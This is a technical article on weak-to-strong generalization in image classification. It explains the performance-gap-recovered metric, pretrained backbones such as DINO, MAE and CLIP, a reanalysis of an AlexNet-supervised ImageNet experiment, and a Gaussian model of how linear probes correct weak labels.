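# Pretrained features and weak-to-strong gains in image classification

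## Weak labels, strong students and pretrained features

In machine learning, a capable model trained on labels from a less accurate model often becomes more accurate than that model, a result called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used small models to supervise large ones as a present-day stand-in for a future problem, people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Most of their experiments use language models, but one in an appendix uses images. In that experiment, simple classifiers on pretrained features learned from labels predicted by AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and were more accurate than AlexNet.

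In these experiments, the student has already been pretrained on a large image collection for some other purpose before it sees the supervisor's labels. When it beats the classifier that labelled its data, the extra accuracy could therefore come from the labels or from pretraining. The labels carry information about the classes, mixed with the supervisor's mistakes. Pretraining doesn't tell the student which classes the task uses, but it may already have placed images of the same class close together in the student's features, so that the student needs the labels for little more than naming the groups. Burns and colleagues lean towards pretraining as the explanation. They argue that the supervisor doesn't need to teach the strong model anything new, only to elicit what it already knows. For images, this idea can be made precise enough to test.

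### The experiment

The experiment needs images with true labels, split into a set for the supervisor, a set for the student and a test set.

1. Train the weak supervisor, the less accurate of the two models, on the first part with its true labels.
2. Run the supervisor on the second part and record its predictions. These are the weak labels. The images must be new to the supervisor, because a classifier usually does better on images it trained on, and labels from those images would hide most of its errors.
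3. Train the strong student, the more capable pretrained model, on the second part with the weak labels. It sees no true label at this stage.
4. Measure both models on the test set against the true labels. The difference is the gain.
5. Go back to the same pretrained student and train it again in the same way on the same images, this time with true labels. Its test accuracy is the ceiling.

A weak label can be hard, meaning the supervisor's most probable class, or soft, meaning its full list of class probabilities. Burns and colleagues used soft labels on their language tasks. They decided when to stop training by the student's accuracy on held-out weak labels, because using the true labels would draw on information that the setup is supposed to withhold. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses the same general setup with images and further splits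 the student's share of the data into 80% for training and 20% for tuning.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test images right, the student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The student gains 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 50%. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well on weak labels as on true ones scores 100%. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, expresses the same ratio in terms of excess risk (error above the lowest achievable) and notes that it usually falls between 0 and 1. It also defines a second ratio that compares the student with the same strong model trained directly on a small set of true labels. If direct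 training gives the lower error, using the weak supervisor was not worthwhile, even if PGR is high.

PGR becomes erratic when the ceiling is close to the supervisor. If the supervisor is still at 60% but the ceiling is 62% and the student 61%, PGR is again 50%. On a test set of 10,000 images, sampling error alone makes each accuracy uncertain by about half a point, and a student that measures half a point higher or lower has a PGR of 75% or 25%. Some of this error cancels because all the models are tested on the same images, but differences between training runs do not cancel. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the student's accuracy becomes an error of $\varepsilon / (\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor})$ in PGR, and the effects of errors in the other two accuracies also have that difference in the denominator. If the ceiling drops below the supervisor, a student that beats the supervisor gets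 a negative PGR.

Dividing by the gap between supervisor and ceiling magnifies the spread in a student's accuracy when it is converted to performance gap recovered (PGR). In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one language-model student reached 77.5 ± 0.9% accuracy under a ceiling of 89.8%, and its PGR was 42.1 ± 4.2%. Those figures imply a gap of about 21 points, and even over a gap that wide the spread grew almost fivefold. Over a two-point gap, the same 0.9-point spread in accuracy would have become a 45-point spread in PGR. Averaging over repeated runs helps reduce this noise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which uses AlexNet to supervise a much stronger pretrained network, averages its image results over 10 runs.

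Repetition does not fix another weakness of PGR, which is that it measures each student against its own ceiling. For example, one student of the 60% supervisor might reach 70% with a ceiling of 80%, while another reaches 72% with a ceiling of 90%. The second is the better classifier but has the lower PGR, 40% against 50%. Comparisons between pretrained networks therefore need the gain in percentage points as well as the PGR.

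### Backbones, probes and fine-tuning

The backbone is a pretrained network $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a feature vector $z = f(x)$, a list of $d$ numbers. ViT-B/8, a backbone that recurs in this literature, is a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and processes them jointly. Its feature vector has $d = 768$ entries.

A linear probe is the simplest classifier that can be trained on top of a frozen backbone. For each class $k$ it computes a score $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$ to give the label of each training image a high probability. For 1,000 classes on ViT-B/8 this comes to about 769,000 trainable weights, against 85 million in the backbone. The probe can only draw flat boundaries through feature space, and classes that such boundaries can separate are called linearly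 separable in those features. The test accuracy of a probe trained on true labels measures how close a set of classes comes to being linearly separable. Burns and colleagues propose this accuracy as one measure of how salient a concept is, meaning how strongly the pretrained model represents it and how easily training can bring it out.

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, adds a new classifier, and trains the classifier and the whole backbone together. This usually gives higher accuracy, but because the features change during training, it is harder to tell where the accuracy came from. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, preferred linear classifiers for judging pretrained networks because fine-tuning adapts the features to each dataset and can hide what pretraining failed to learn. A frozen backbone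 has the same advantage in a weak-to-strong experiment, since the weak labels cannot have shaped its features.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that accuracy varied widely under both procedures when they changed settings such as the learning rate. A small difference between two backbones may therefore reflect how the probe was trained.

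### Three ways to pretrain without class labels

**Self-distillation.** DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of one image. It keeps two copies of the network, which the paper calls student and teacher. Here they are called the trained copy and the averaged copy, to avoid confusion with the strong student and the weak supervisor. The method cuts two large crops and several small ones from an image. The trained copy processes all of them, the averaged copy only the large ones, and each copy turns a crop into a probability distribution over $K$ outputs with no preset meaning. The loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum P_{\text{averaged}}(x)\log P_{\text{trained}}(x')$, summed over pairs of different crops $x$ and $x'$. It is small when, for example, the trained copy can predict from a small crop of a dog's fur what the averaged copy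 outputs for a large crop showing most of the dog. Only the trained copy learns from the loss, and the averaged copy's weights are a running average of the trained copy's. Both copies could satisfy the loss by giving the same constant output for every image, so the method also re-centres and sharpens the averaged copy's outputs. No step refers to a class, but class information can still enter through the choice of images, since DINO learned from ImageNet's photographs with the labels removed. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, added a second loss, in which the trained copy predicts the averaged copy's outputs for patches hidden from it, and *DINOv3* (2025) keeps both losses.

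**Masked-image reconstruction.** *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides a random 75% of an image's patches. The backbone processes the visible patches, and a small decoder network predicts the pixels of the hidden ones. The loss is the mean squared error between the predicted and true pixels, computed only on the hidden patches. Pretraining needs no class labels because the targets come from the image itself, and only the backbone is kept afterward. The high masking rate matters because neighbouring patches are similar, so with few patches hidden, a network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures without recognising what the image shows.

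**Image-text contrastive training.** CLIP, the subject of the paper by Radford and colleagues, learns from 400 million images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. It trains an image network and a text network together. For a batch of $N$ pairs it computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every text $j$, a table of $N \times N$ numbers, and the loss rewards a high similarity on the diagonal, where image and text belong together. For one image the loss is

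$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

with $\tau$ a learned scale, and a mirror-image term makes each text pick out its image. $N$ was 32,768. Nobody assigned these images to a fixed list of classes. The case for calling CLIP label-free is still weaker than for DINO or MAE, because a caption often names the thing in the picture, and the search terms behind the dataset included the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its class names. Burns and colleagues call this general worry pretraining leakage: the strong model has met the task, directly or indirectly, before the experiment begins.

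### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that, with the weak supervisor fixed, a strong student gains more when the classes are more linearly separable in its backbone's features. One can test this by measuring several backbones with a linear probe on true labels, training a student from each on the same weak labels, and checking whether the gains rank in the same order as the probe accuracies. The hypothesis fails if students whose backbones separate the classes less well regularly gain more. Very different gains at equal probe accuracy would also count against it, since something other than separability would then be causing the difference.

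Part of the hypothesis is true almost by construction when the student is itself a linear probe. Its probe accuracy on true labels is then the ceiling, and by the definition of PGR the gain equals PGR times the distance from supervisor to ceiling. A higher ceiling therefore gives a larger gain unless PGR falls enough to offset it. With a supervisor at 60%, a student with a ceiling of 70% and a PGR of 60% gains 6 points, and a student with a ceiling of 80% gains more only if its PGR is above 30%. For a fully fine-tuned student, the ceiling and the probe accuracy are different quantities, so the hypothesis could more easily be false. MAE is a good test of that case because He and colleagues found its features less linearly separable than those of MoCo v3, a contrastive method, but better once they also trained even one of the backbone's top layers.

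Language models provide some support for the hypothesis. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment on hundreds of checkpoints saved during pretraining and found that students did better as the models came to encode concepts as linear directions. But later checkpoints are also better in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that linearity caused the gains.

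Student capacity could explain the gain without pretraining, because a larger network can represent class boundaries that the supervisor cannot. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses this mathematically for a linear convolutional network that supervises a two-layer nonlinear one on artificial data. Some students classify this data without error, although every linear supervisor makes mistakes. Training on weak labels either brings the student near the optimum or fails through overfitting. Yao and colleagues regard pretraining as the central mechanism in language models, but grant that capacity or strong regularisation can produce gains without it. Among image backbones, capacity and separability tend to rise together. Burns and colleagues used ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 for images, and ViT-B/8 has both nearly four times the weights and the higher probe accuracy, so a larger gain for ViT-B/8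 would fit either explanation.

Given unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly reproduces the supervisor and has a PGR of zero, so any gain requires something that keeps the student from copying. Fixed features under a linear classifier could do that, but so could regularisation or early stopping, which makes them rival explanations. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that choosing the stopping point by the true labels, which amounts to cheating, raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stronger regularisation through weight decay and dropout gave no significant improvement. The details of probe training matter for images too. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) kept Burns and colleagues' supervisor and ViT-B/8 features, replaced the single probe with a weighted mixture of 100, and got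 a more accurate student.

Of the rival explanations, the kind of errors the supervisor makes is the hardest to hold constant. In a synthetic test on science questions, Burns and colleagues trained weak probes on a subset of a language model's features and gave the student all of them, so that it could in principle reproduce every mistake. The student hardly improved on its supervisors. When they instead made labels of the same accuracy by flipping true labels at random, the student far surpassed its labels, though its features were the same. Using one supervisor for every backbone fixes which images carry wrong labels, but not how easily each backbone's features can reproduce those mistakes. Two backbones with equal probe accuracy may differ in this, and counting how often each student repeats the supervisor's answer on images the supervisor got wrong would show whether they do.

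## An AlexNet supervisor and DINO students on ImageNet

Later image studies copied the design of an experiment in the appendix of Burns and colleagues' paper. In the original experiment, the weak supervisor is AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's labelled training set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet then labels ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which it never trained on. The strong students are linear probes on two frozen DINO backbones, ViT-B/8 and the convolutional network ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 features per image.

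Each probe is trained on 40,000 of the validation images with AlexNet's labels and tested on the remaining 10,000. The code released by Burns and colleagues uses soft labels. The ceilings come from the same 40,000 images. AlexNet classifies 56.6% of the images correctly.

| Backbone | Student | Ceiling | Gain over AlexNet | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
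| ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

### Accuracy and PGR rank the backbones differently

ViT-B/8 gives a more accurate student and a larger gain than ResNet-50, but its student covers a smaller share of the distance from AlexNet to its ceiling. That distance is 18.3 points for ViT-B/8 and 7.1 for ResNet-50, and the students end 10.7 and 3.0 points short of their ceilings, respectively. So "better features give better weak-to-strong generalization" holds here for accuracy but not for PGR. To match ResNet-50's PGR, the ViT-B/8 student would need 67.2% accuracy.

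The hypothesis that separability drives the gain concerns the gain in points, and the result favours it on that measure. The test was easy, though, because the ViT-B/8 student had so much more room below its ceiling that it needed a PGR of only 22.4% to gain more than the ResNet-50 student did. With only two backbones, chance would also put them in the right order half the time.

The accuracies also give a lower bound on how many of AlexNet's mistakes the students correct. AlexNet misclassifies 43.4% of the images. The ViT-B/8 student must have corrected at least 7.6 of those 43.4 percentage points, or more than one mistake in six. It must have corrected more if it misclassified any images that AlexNet got right.

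### Ceilings from 40,000 labels

The PGR values in the table use ceilings measured with 40,000 true labels, about 40 per class. Caron and colleagues trained probes on the same two backbones with the full labelled training set and reached 75.3% with ResNet-50 and 80.1% with ViT-B/8. Against those ceilings, the ResNet-50 student recovers 4.1 of 18.7 points, a PGR of 21.9%, and the ViT-B/8 student recovers 7.6 of 23.5 points, a PGR of 32.3%, which reverses the order of the two backbones in the table.

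The reversal happens because ResNet-50 depends much more on having many labels. When the training set shrinks from its full size to 40,000 images, ResNet-50 loses 11.6 points and ViT-B/8 loses only 5.2. One likely reason is that the probe has to learn 2.05 million weights on ResNet-50 from those 40,000 images, but only 769,000 on ViT-B/8. Another is how tightly the features group images of the same class. Caron and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the dominant class among the 20 most similar labelled images. It scored 77.4% on ViT-B/8, close to the linear probe's 80.1%, but 67.5% on ResNet-50, well below the probe's 75.3%. The probe needs fewer labels when images of a class already lie close together, because it has less to learn about which directions in feature space matter.

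Further probes by Caron and colleagues fit this account. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S/16, a smaller DINO transformer with about as many weights. When they cut the labels from 100% to 1%, the ResNet-50 probe's accuracy fell from 72.1% to 55.1%, and the ViT-S/16 probe's fell from 75.7% to 64.5%.

Which ceiling to use depends on the question. The student and the 40,000-label ceiling differ only in whether their labels are correct, so the original PGR isolates the effect of AlexNet's mistakes. With the full-data ceiling, PGR also reflects the student's smaller number of labels, a disadvantage that more weak labels might have reduced. The ImageNet training images would be awkward for testing this because AlexNet was trained on them, so its labels there would be unusually accurate.

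The published probes also had a more favorable setup. Caron and colleagues trained them for 100 epochs (passes through the data), applied random crops and flips to the images, tuned the learning rate for each model, and doubled the length of the ViT-B feature vector by appending an average over the image's patches. The 72.1% for ResNet-50 comes from a probe trained without crops and flips. Using it as the ceiling raises the ResNet-50 student's PGR to 26.5%, still below the 32.3% of ViT-B/8. The ViT-B/8 ceiling would have to exceed 85% for the two to be equal, so the reversal does not depend on these details.

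### Training length and repeated runs

Burns and colleagues also trained the two students for different lengths of time, 20 epochs for ResNet-50 and 5 for ViT-B/8, with the same optimiser and learning rate. In their code, the student and the ceiling for each backbone train for the same number of epochs, so training length can confound the comparison between backbones but not the PGR for either one. More epochs give a probe more time to fit AlexNet's mistakes, while too few may leave it undertrained, so it is hard to guess whether equal training would widen or narrow the 3.5-point gap between the students.

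Burns and colleagues don't explain how they chose 20 and 5. After every epoch, their code scores the probe against the true labels of the 10,000 test images, and it sets no images aside for tuning. If those scores guided the choice, true labels helped tune the students.

The code came with results for the same experiment that differ from the paper's. AlexNet's accuracy is again 56.6%, but the ResNet-50 student reaches 61.9% against a ceiling of 64.5%, and the ViT-B/8 student reaches 66.6% against a ceiling of 74.0%. The next table gives the PGR for both sets of results, first with the 40,000-label ceilings and then with the full-data ceilings from Caron and colleagues.

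| Results | Backbone | Gain | PGR, 40,000-label ceiling | PGR, full-data ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | ResNet-50 | 4.1 points | 57.8% | 21.9% |
| Paper | ViT-B/8 | 7.6 points | 41.5% | 32.3% |
| Released code | ResNet-50 | 5.3 points | 67.1% | 28.3% |
| Released code | ViT-B/8 | 10.0 points | 57.5% | 42.6% |

ViT-B/8 has the larger gain in both sets of results, and in both the order of the PGRs depends on the ceiling. The PGR values are much less stable. Burns and colleagues warn that results may not reproduce exactly because of randomness, but chance in the choice of test images probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The ViT-B/8 student's accuracy rose by 2.4 points while its ceiling fell by 0.9, and an easier set of test images should have raised both. The training of the probe probably changed too. The code uses batches of 100 images where the paper gives 128, but that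 change seems too small to account for the difference.

The code also introduces a smaller error by measuring AlexNet on all 50,000 validation images but the students on only 10,000 of them. AlexNet's accuracy on those 10,000 could easily be half a point higher or lower than 56.6%. That would move ResNet-50's PGR by about 3 points, because its gap is narrow.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* repeated the ViT-B/8 half of the experiment with a tuned learning rate and training length. Averaged over 10 runs, the student reached 66.8% with a supervisor at 54.9% and a ceiling of 74.5%, for a PGR of 61.0%. The same pair of architectures now has three PGRs, from 41.5% to 61.0%, a wider spread than the 16 points between the two backbones in the original experiment. The three ceilings are within a point of each other, so most of the spread comes from the student's accuracy,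 with a little from the weaker AlexNet in the tuned runs. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* also got a better ViT-B/8 student by changing only how the probe trains. A tuned ResNet-50 student might improve as well, so these reruns cast doubt on the size of the PGR difference but don't settle which backbone has the higher PGR.

### How much better features would help

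Because the backbones stay frozen, whatever a student knows beyond AlexNet's labels comes from its features, including anything the backbone's architecture contributes.

The data don't support a prediction of how much a better backbone would improve the student. In the paper's results, the ceiling rises by 11.2 points from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 and the student by 3.5, or about 0.31 points of student accuracy for each point of ceiling. In the results released with the code, the rate is about 0.49. For a hypothetical backbone with a ceiling of 85%, extending a straight line through the paper's results would give a student accuracy of 67.4%, while doing the same with the code's results would give 72.0%. These predictions differ by almost 5 points even though they come from two runs of the same experiment. Each run also has only two backbones, which is too few to give any reason to expect a straight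 line.

There may be no fixed rate either, because backbones can differ in how easily their features reproduce AlexNet's mistakes. For example, AlexNet might tend to call any large dog standing in snow a wolf. A linear probe could learn this mistake more easily from features that record the background in detail than from features that mostly discard it. If a backbone is better at telling dogs from wolves but also better at representing snow, its student might gain less than its ceiling suggests.

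### Missing controls

All the figures in the two tables come from one supervisor at one level of accuracy. A supervisor at 70% would be more accurate than the ResNet-50 student even if that student were trained on true labels, and the ViT-B/8 student would have fewer than 5 points to recover. The figures also reflect only one pattern of mistakes. Changing the images changes that pattern, and the gain can then disappear. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* used an AlexNet trained on clean photographs to label ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. For 11 of them, the student ended up less accurate than AlexNet. Corruption may degrade the DINO features too, but that student had the same kind of pretraining as the students that gained on clean images.

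Burns and colleagues also don't report a student with random features. That control would freeze a ResNet-50 or ViT-B/8 with untrained weights and fit the same probe to AlexNet's labels, which would separate the contribution of DINO's pretraining from that of the architecture. The probe would very likely do worse than AlexNet even if it were fit to true labels. That result would show that a frozen student needs trained features to gain anything, but not which property of those features matters.

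A more informative test would use a student no stronger than its supervisor, with a backbone whose probe reaches about 56.6% on true labels. If that student still beat AlexNet, some of the gain would come from retraining on many imperfect labels, without better features. The gain would have to be reported in percentage points, because PGR's denominator would be close to zero. A variant that needs no new backbone would train a probe on AlexNet's last hidden layer. AlexNet's output layer is already a linear classifier on that layer, so the probe can reproduce AlexNet exactly. Any difference in accuracy between the two would then come from the limited data and short training, and would give a baseline for judging the DINO students.

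With 1% of ImageNet's true labels, about 13 per class, the ViT-S/16 probe of Caron and colleagues reached 64.5%. The ViT-B/8 student in the paper reached 64.2% with 40,000 AlexNet labels, although ViT-B/8 is the better backbone when both have all the true labels. By this rough comparison, about 13,000 correct labels help a DINO student at least as much as 40,000 from AlexNet. The better student from the released code reached 66.6%, which makes AlexNet's labels look slightly more useful. A probe on ViT-B/8 with a small set of true labels would give a firmer answer.

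The released code also measures directly how much the students copy AlexNet, by counting how often the two give the same answer on the test images, but Burns and colleagues left that count out of their published image results. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a ViT-B/8 student with 64.2% accuracy corrects a few of AlexNet's mistakes and changes little else, or corrects many and adds a good number of its own.

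## How a linear probe corrects wrong labels

Each training image slightly shifts the weights of a linear probe. Label errors mostly cancel when they shift the weights in unrelated directions, but they add up when they follow a pattern in the features. A model simple enough to solve by hand shows how much a student can gain in each case.

### Two clouds of features

Take two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose features form two round clouds:

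$$x = y\mu u + z$$

Here $u$ is a unit vector pointing from the midpoint between the clouds towards the centre of the positive class, $\mu$ is half the distance between the two centres, and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise in all $d$ dimensions. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of $u \cdot x$ and is right with probability $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. A larger $\mu$ makes the classes easier to separate linearly, so the best accuracy rises from 69.1% at $\mu = 0.5$ to 97.7% at $\mu = 2$. Theorists often use this kind of data. For example, *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) studies a single-layer classifier trained on two such clouds with randomly flipped labels.

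The probe here is the simplest one available, the average of label times feature over $n$ images:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde{y}_i x_i$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the weak label. It predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$.

### Random errors

Suppose the weak labels are the true labels with a fraction $\varepsilon$ flipped at random, without regard to the features. Each term of the average splits into two parts:

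$$\tilde{y}_i x_i = (\tilde{y}_i y_i)\,\mu u + \tilde{y}_i z_i$$

The product $\tilde{y}_i y_i$ is $+1$ for a correct label and $-1$ for a wrong one, so it averages $1 - 2\varepsilon$. In the other part, the label only changes the sign of noise that is symmetric anyway, so the average over $n$ images is Gaussian noise with variance $1/n$ in each dimension and a squared length of about $d/n$. The probe therefore points along $u$ with strength $(1-2\varepsilon)\mu$, plus noise. On a new image, $w \cdot x$ has a mean of $\mu\,(w \cdot u)$ on the correct side and a standard deviation of $|w|$, which gives

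$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\,(1-2\varepsilon)\,\mu}{\sqrt{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\mu^2 + d/n}}\right)$$

The formula leaves out small chance variations along $u$ itself.

With 30% of the labels wrong, $d/n = 0.1$ and $\mu = 2$, the fraction is $1.6/\sqrt{0.74} = 1.86$, and the student reaches 96.9% accuracy. For ViT-B/8, which has 768 features, $d/n = 0.1$ means 7,680 images. With true labels, the fraction is $4/\sqrt{4.1} = 1.98$ and the ceiling is 97.6%. The student trained on the wrong labels is therefore within one percentage point of its ceiling, and its PGR is 97%.

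Random flips shrink the useful part of $w$ but don't change its direction. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $1-2\varepsilon$ shows that $n$ noisy labels are equivalent to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 n$ true ones. When 30% of the labels are wrong, that factor is 0.16, so the 7,680 noisy labels are worth about 1,230 true ones. More images can make up for this loss. By the formula, the student becomes more accurate than its 70%-correct labels after about 90 images.

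A linear probe can't correct wrong labels if the features separate the classes poorly. At $\mu = 0.5$, with the same labels and the same number of images, the student gets 60.5%, far below the 70% accuracy of its training labels, and its ceiling is only 66.4%. More data can't bring the student up to 70%, because even the best classifier on these features gets 69.1%. The supervisor must therefore be using information that the student's features lack. PGR is useless here because it is about 260% even though the student is 9.5 points less accurate than its supervisor.

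### Errors the student can copy

A real supervisor's mistakes depend on the image. In the extreme case, the supervisor is itself a linear classifier in the student's feature space but uses a wrong direction, so $\tilde{y} = \text{sign}(v \cdot x)$ for some unit vector $v$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\mu\, u \cdot v)$. An accuracy of 70% at $\mu = 2$ requires $u \cdot v = 0.262$, so $v$ is about 75 degrees from the right direction, $u$.

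The noise no longer cancels, because the supervisor tends to label an image positive when its noise happens to lie along $v$. With unlimited images the averaging probe converges to

$$w = (2 \cdot 0.7 - 1)\,\mu u + 2\varphi(\mu\, u \cdot v)\,v = 0.8\,u + 0.695\,v$$

where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. The part along $u$ is exactly what random flips would leave, and the part along $v$ is what the student has copied. The mixture is 95.1% accurate, against 97.7% for the best classifier. Training on the supervisor's raw score $v \cdot x$ instead of its hard label gives nearly the same result, 94.6%.

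A probe trained until it fits every weak label does much worse. The direction $v$ reproduces all of these labels, and with unlimited data no other direction does, so the student ends up matching its supervisor, with 70% accuracy. Both probes were trained on the same features and labels, and differ only in how closely they fit the labels.

Ridge regression covers the range between the two. It minimises the mean squared difference between $w \cdot x$ and the label plus a penalty $\lambda |w|^2$, and in this model its accuracy with unlimited images has an exact solution:

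| Penalty $\lambda$ | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.3% |
| 1 | 81.0% |
| 5 | 90.7% |
| 20 | 94.0% |
| very large | 95.1% |

With no penalty, the student stays slightly above 70% only because squared error does not fit hard labels perfectly. With a very large penalty, the ridge regression weights point in the same direction as the averaging probe. The first step of gradient descent on logistic regression from zero weights also points in that direction, which is why stopping early works much like a penalty.

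The probe favours $u$ because of the shape of the features, even though $v$ fits the weak labels better. The features have a variance of 5 along $u$, because the two clouds lie far apart in that direction, and a variance of 1 in every direction perpendicular to it. Gradient descent from zero weights makes its fastest progress along directions of high variance, and a penalty on the weights has the least effect there. Pretraining could help by making the difference between the classes one of the largest differences among the features, so that a lightly trained probe learns it before it learns to copy the supervisor's mistakes. If the largest variation is instead something correlated with the mistakes, such as the background of the photograph, early stopping favours the wrong direction.

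Greater separability raises the gain in this model too, and here it also raises PGR. With the supervisor held at 70% accuracy, reducing $\mu$ from 2 to 1 lowers PGR from 90% to 60%. At $\mu = 1$, the averaging probe gets 78.5% and the best classifier gets 84.1%. PGR falls partly because, although a supervisor needs a better direction to reach 70% when the clouds are closer together, the copied part of the probe also grows relative to the useful part.

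Other theoretical work also finds that label correction depends on how closely a model fits its training labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a linear classifier trained on two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions with 40% of the labels flipped. The classifier first learned the true labels and later memorised the wrong ones, so even random errors can do harm if training runs long enough on limited data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* reports a similar pattern when data are abundant, in which its nonlinear student corrects the labels early on but may get worse if overtrained. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in ridge regression a student can do better than a teacher whose penalty was too small.

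Labelling fresh images with the student and training again on those labels can improve accuracy further. In the worked model, a second round of averaging raises accuracy from 95.1% to 97.7%, which is practically the optimum. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves a general version for a broad class of two-cloud data. If the initial labeller's error is below a fixed constant, self-training can come arbitrarily close to the best classifier. The result depends on the shape of the data and on regularisation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) reports that self-training may fail to find the core features at all without regularisation.

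Averaging cannot remove all of the teacher's error. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theory of linear regression, separates the teacher's variance, which a student can filter out, from its structural deficiency, the part of the true answer that the teacher cannot represent. The deficiency limits how well the student can do, because matching the teacher makes it lose information it could have learned. The averaging probe avoids most of this loss because the labels are still 70% right and the clouds are far apart, but the 2.6 points it lacks at the end are the same kind of loss.

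### Burns and colleagues' synthetic supervisors

Burns and colleagues ran a test on science questions that closely resembles the worked model. Their students were more accurate than their training labels when the errors were random flips, but not when the students could copy the errors. The features came from a language model of intermediate size in the GPT-4 family, so the results bear on images only by analogy.

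The copyable supervisors were logistic regressions on the first $k$ of the model's features. Burns and colleagues trained each one on 10,000 examples and used it to label the remaining 13,000. The students, logistic regressions on all the features, agreed with their supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had learned its mistakes. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were finite and the regression had a light penalty. In the worked model, these students fall near the top of the ridge table.

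In a third condition, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was roughly as accurate as those labels had been before the flips. It removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's systematic ones, much as the two parts of $w$ would suggest.

They then built several sets of weak labels for each of a number of language tasks. Every set had the error rate of a real weak model, but the errors fell on different examples: random ones, the longest questions, the shortest questions, the questions where a strong model trained on true labels was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets. During training, students given a real weak model's errors often improved for a while and then overfitted. Overfitting came much sooner when the errors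 fell on the longest questions, which a model can detect easily. With random errors, students often kept improving to the end.

In the last test, they made copying trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into every question. Average PGR fell to 0.2%, from around 20% on the original tasks. A training loss that rewards the student for confidently disagreeing with its labels raised PGR to about 80% on the original tasks but to only 4.6% on the modified ones.

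Burns and colleagues also found that, on their ordinary language tasks, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This gives some support to the idea that better pretrained models resist bad labels, but the finding comes from fine-tuned language models, and Burns and colleagues expected that models far beyond human ability might be very good at imitating human errors.

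### Pretrained features and label noise

Researchers studying noisy labels noticed the benefit of pretraining before the term "weak-to-strong generalization" existed. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) pretrained a ResNet-50 using only the classification dataset's own images, without labels, and then fine-tuned the whole network on noisy labels. They pretrained it with SimCLR, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart those of different images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network scored 67.9% with half of the labels randomised, against 46.7% for an ordinary network without pretraining in earlier work. The two networks had different architectures, so pretraining may not account for the whole 21-point difference.

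*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) offers an explanation for the case where the backbone is frozen. The features of all training images form a matrix, whose singular values measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. Suppose the images fall into $\bar{K}$ compact sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within the class fruit, and altered copies of images from different sub-classes rarely resemble each other. Then contrastive pretraining produces $\bar{K}$ large singular values, whose directions line up with the true classes, and the rest are small.

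A ridge-regularised probe on such features fits the large directions easily but barely fits the small ones, so it fits little of the label noise that is spread over all directions. In Xue and colleagues' bound for Gaussian label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the main noise term is about $\sigma^2 \bar{K}/n$. This term corresponds to $d/n$ in the two-cloud model, but it depends on the number of sub-classes instead of the number of feature dimensions, so a backbone with thousands of features need not be more vulnerable to label noise than one with hundreds.

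The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Classes that form compact, distinct groups are already close to linearly separable, so the theorem shows that separable features protect against label noise, but not whether a given backbone has such features. It also measures accuracy on the training images against their true labels, although this closely tracked test accuracy in Xue and colleagues' experiments.

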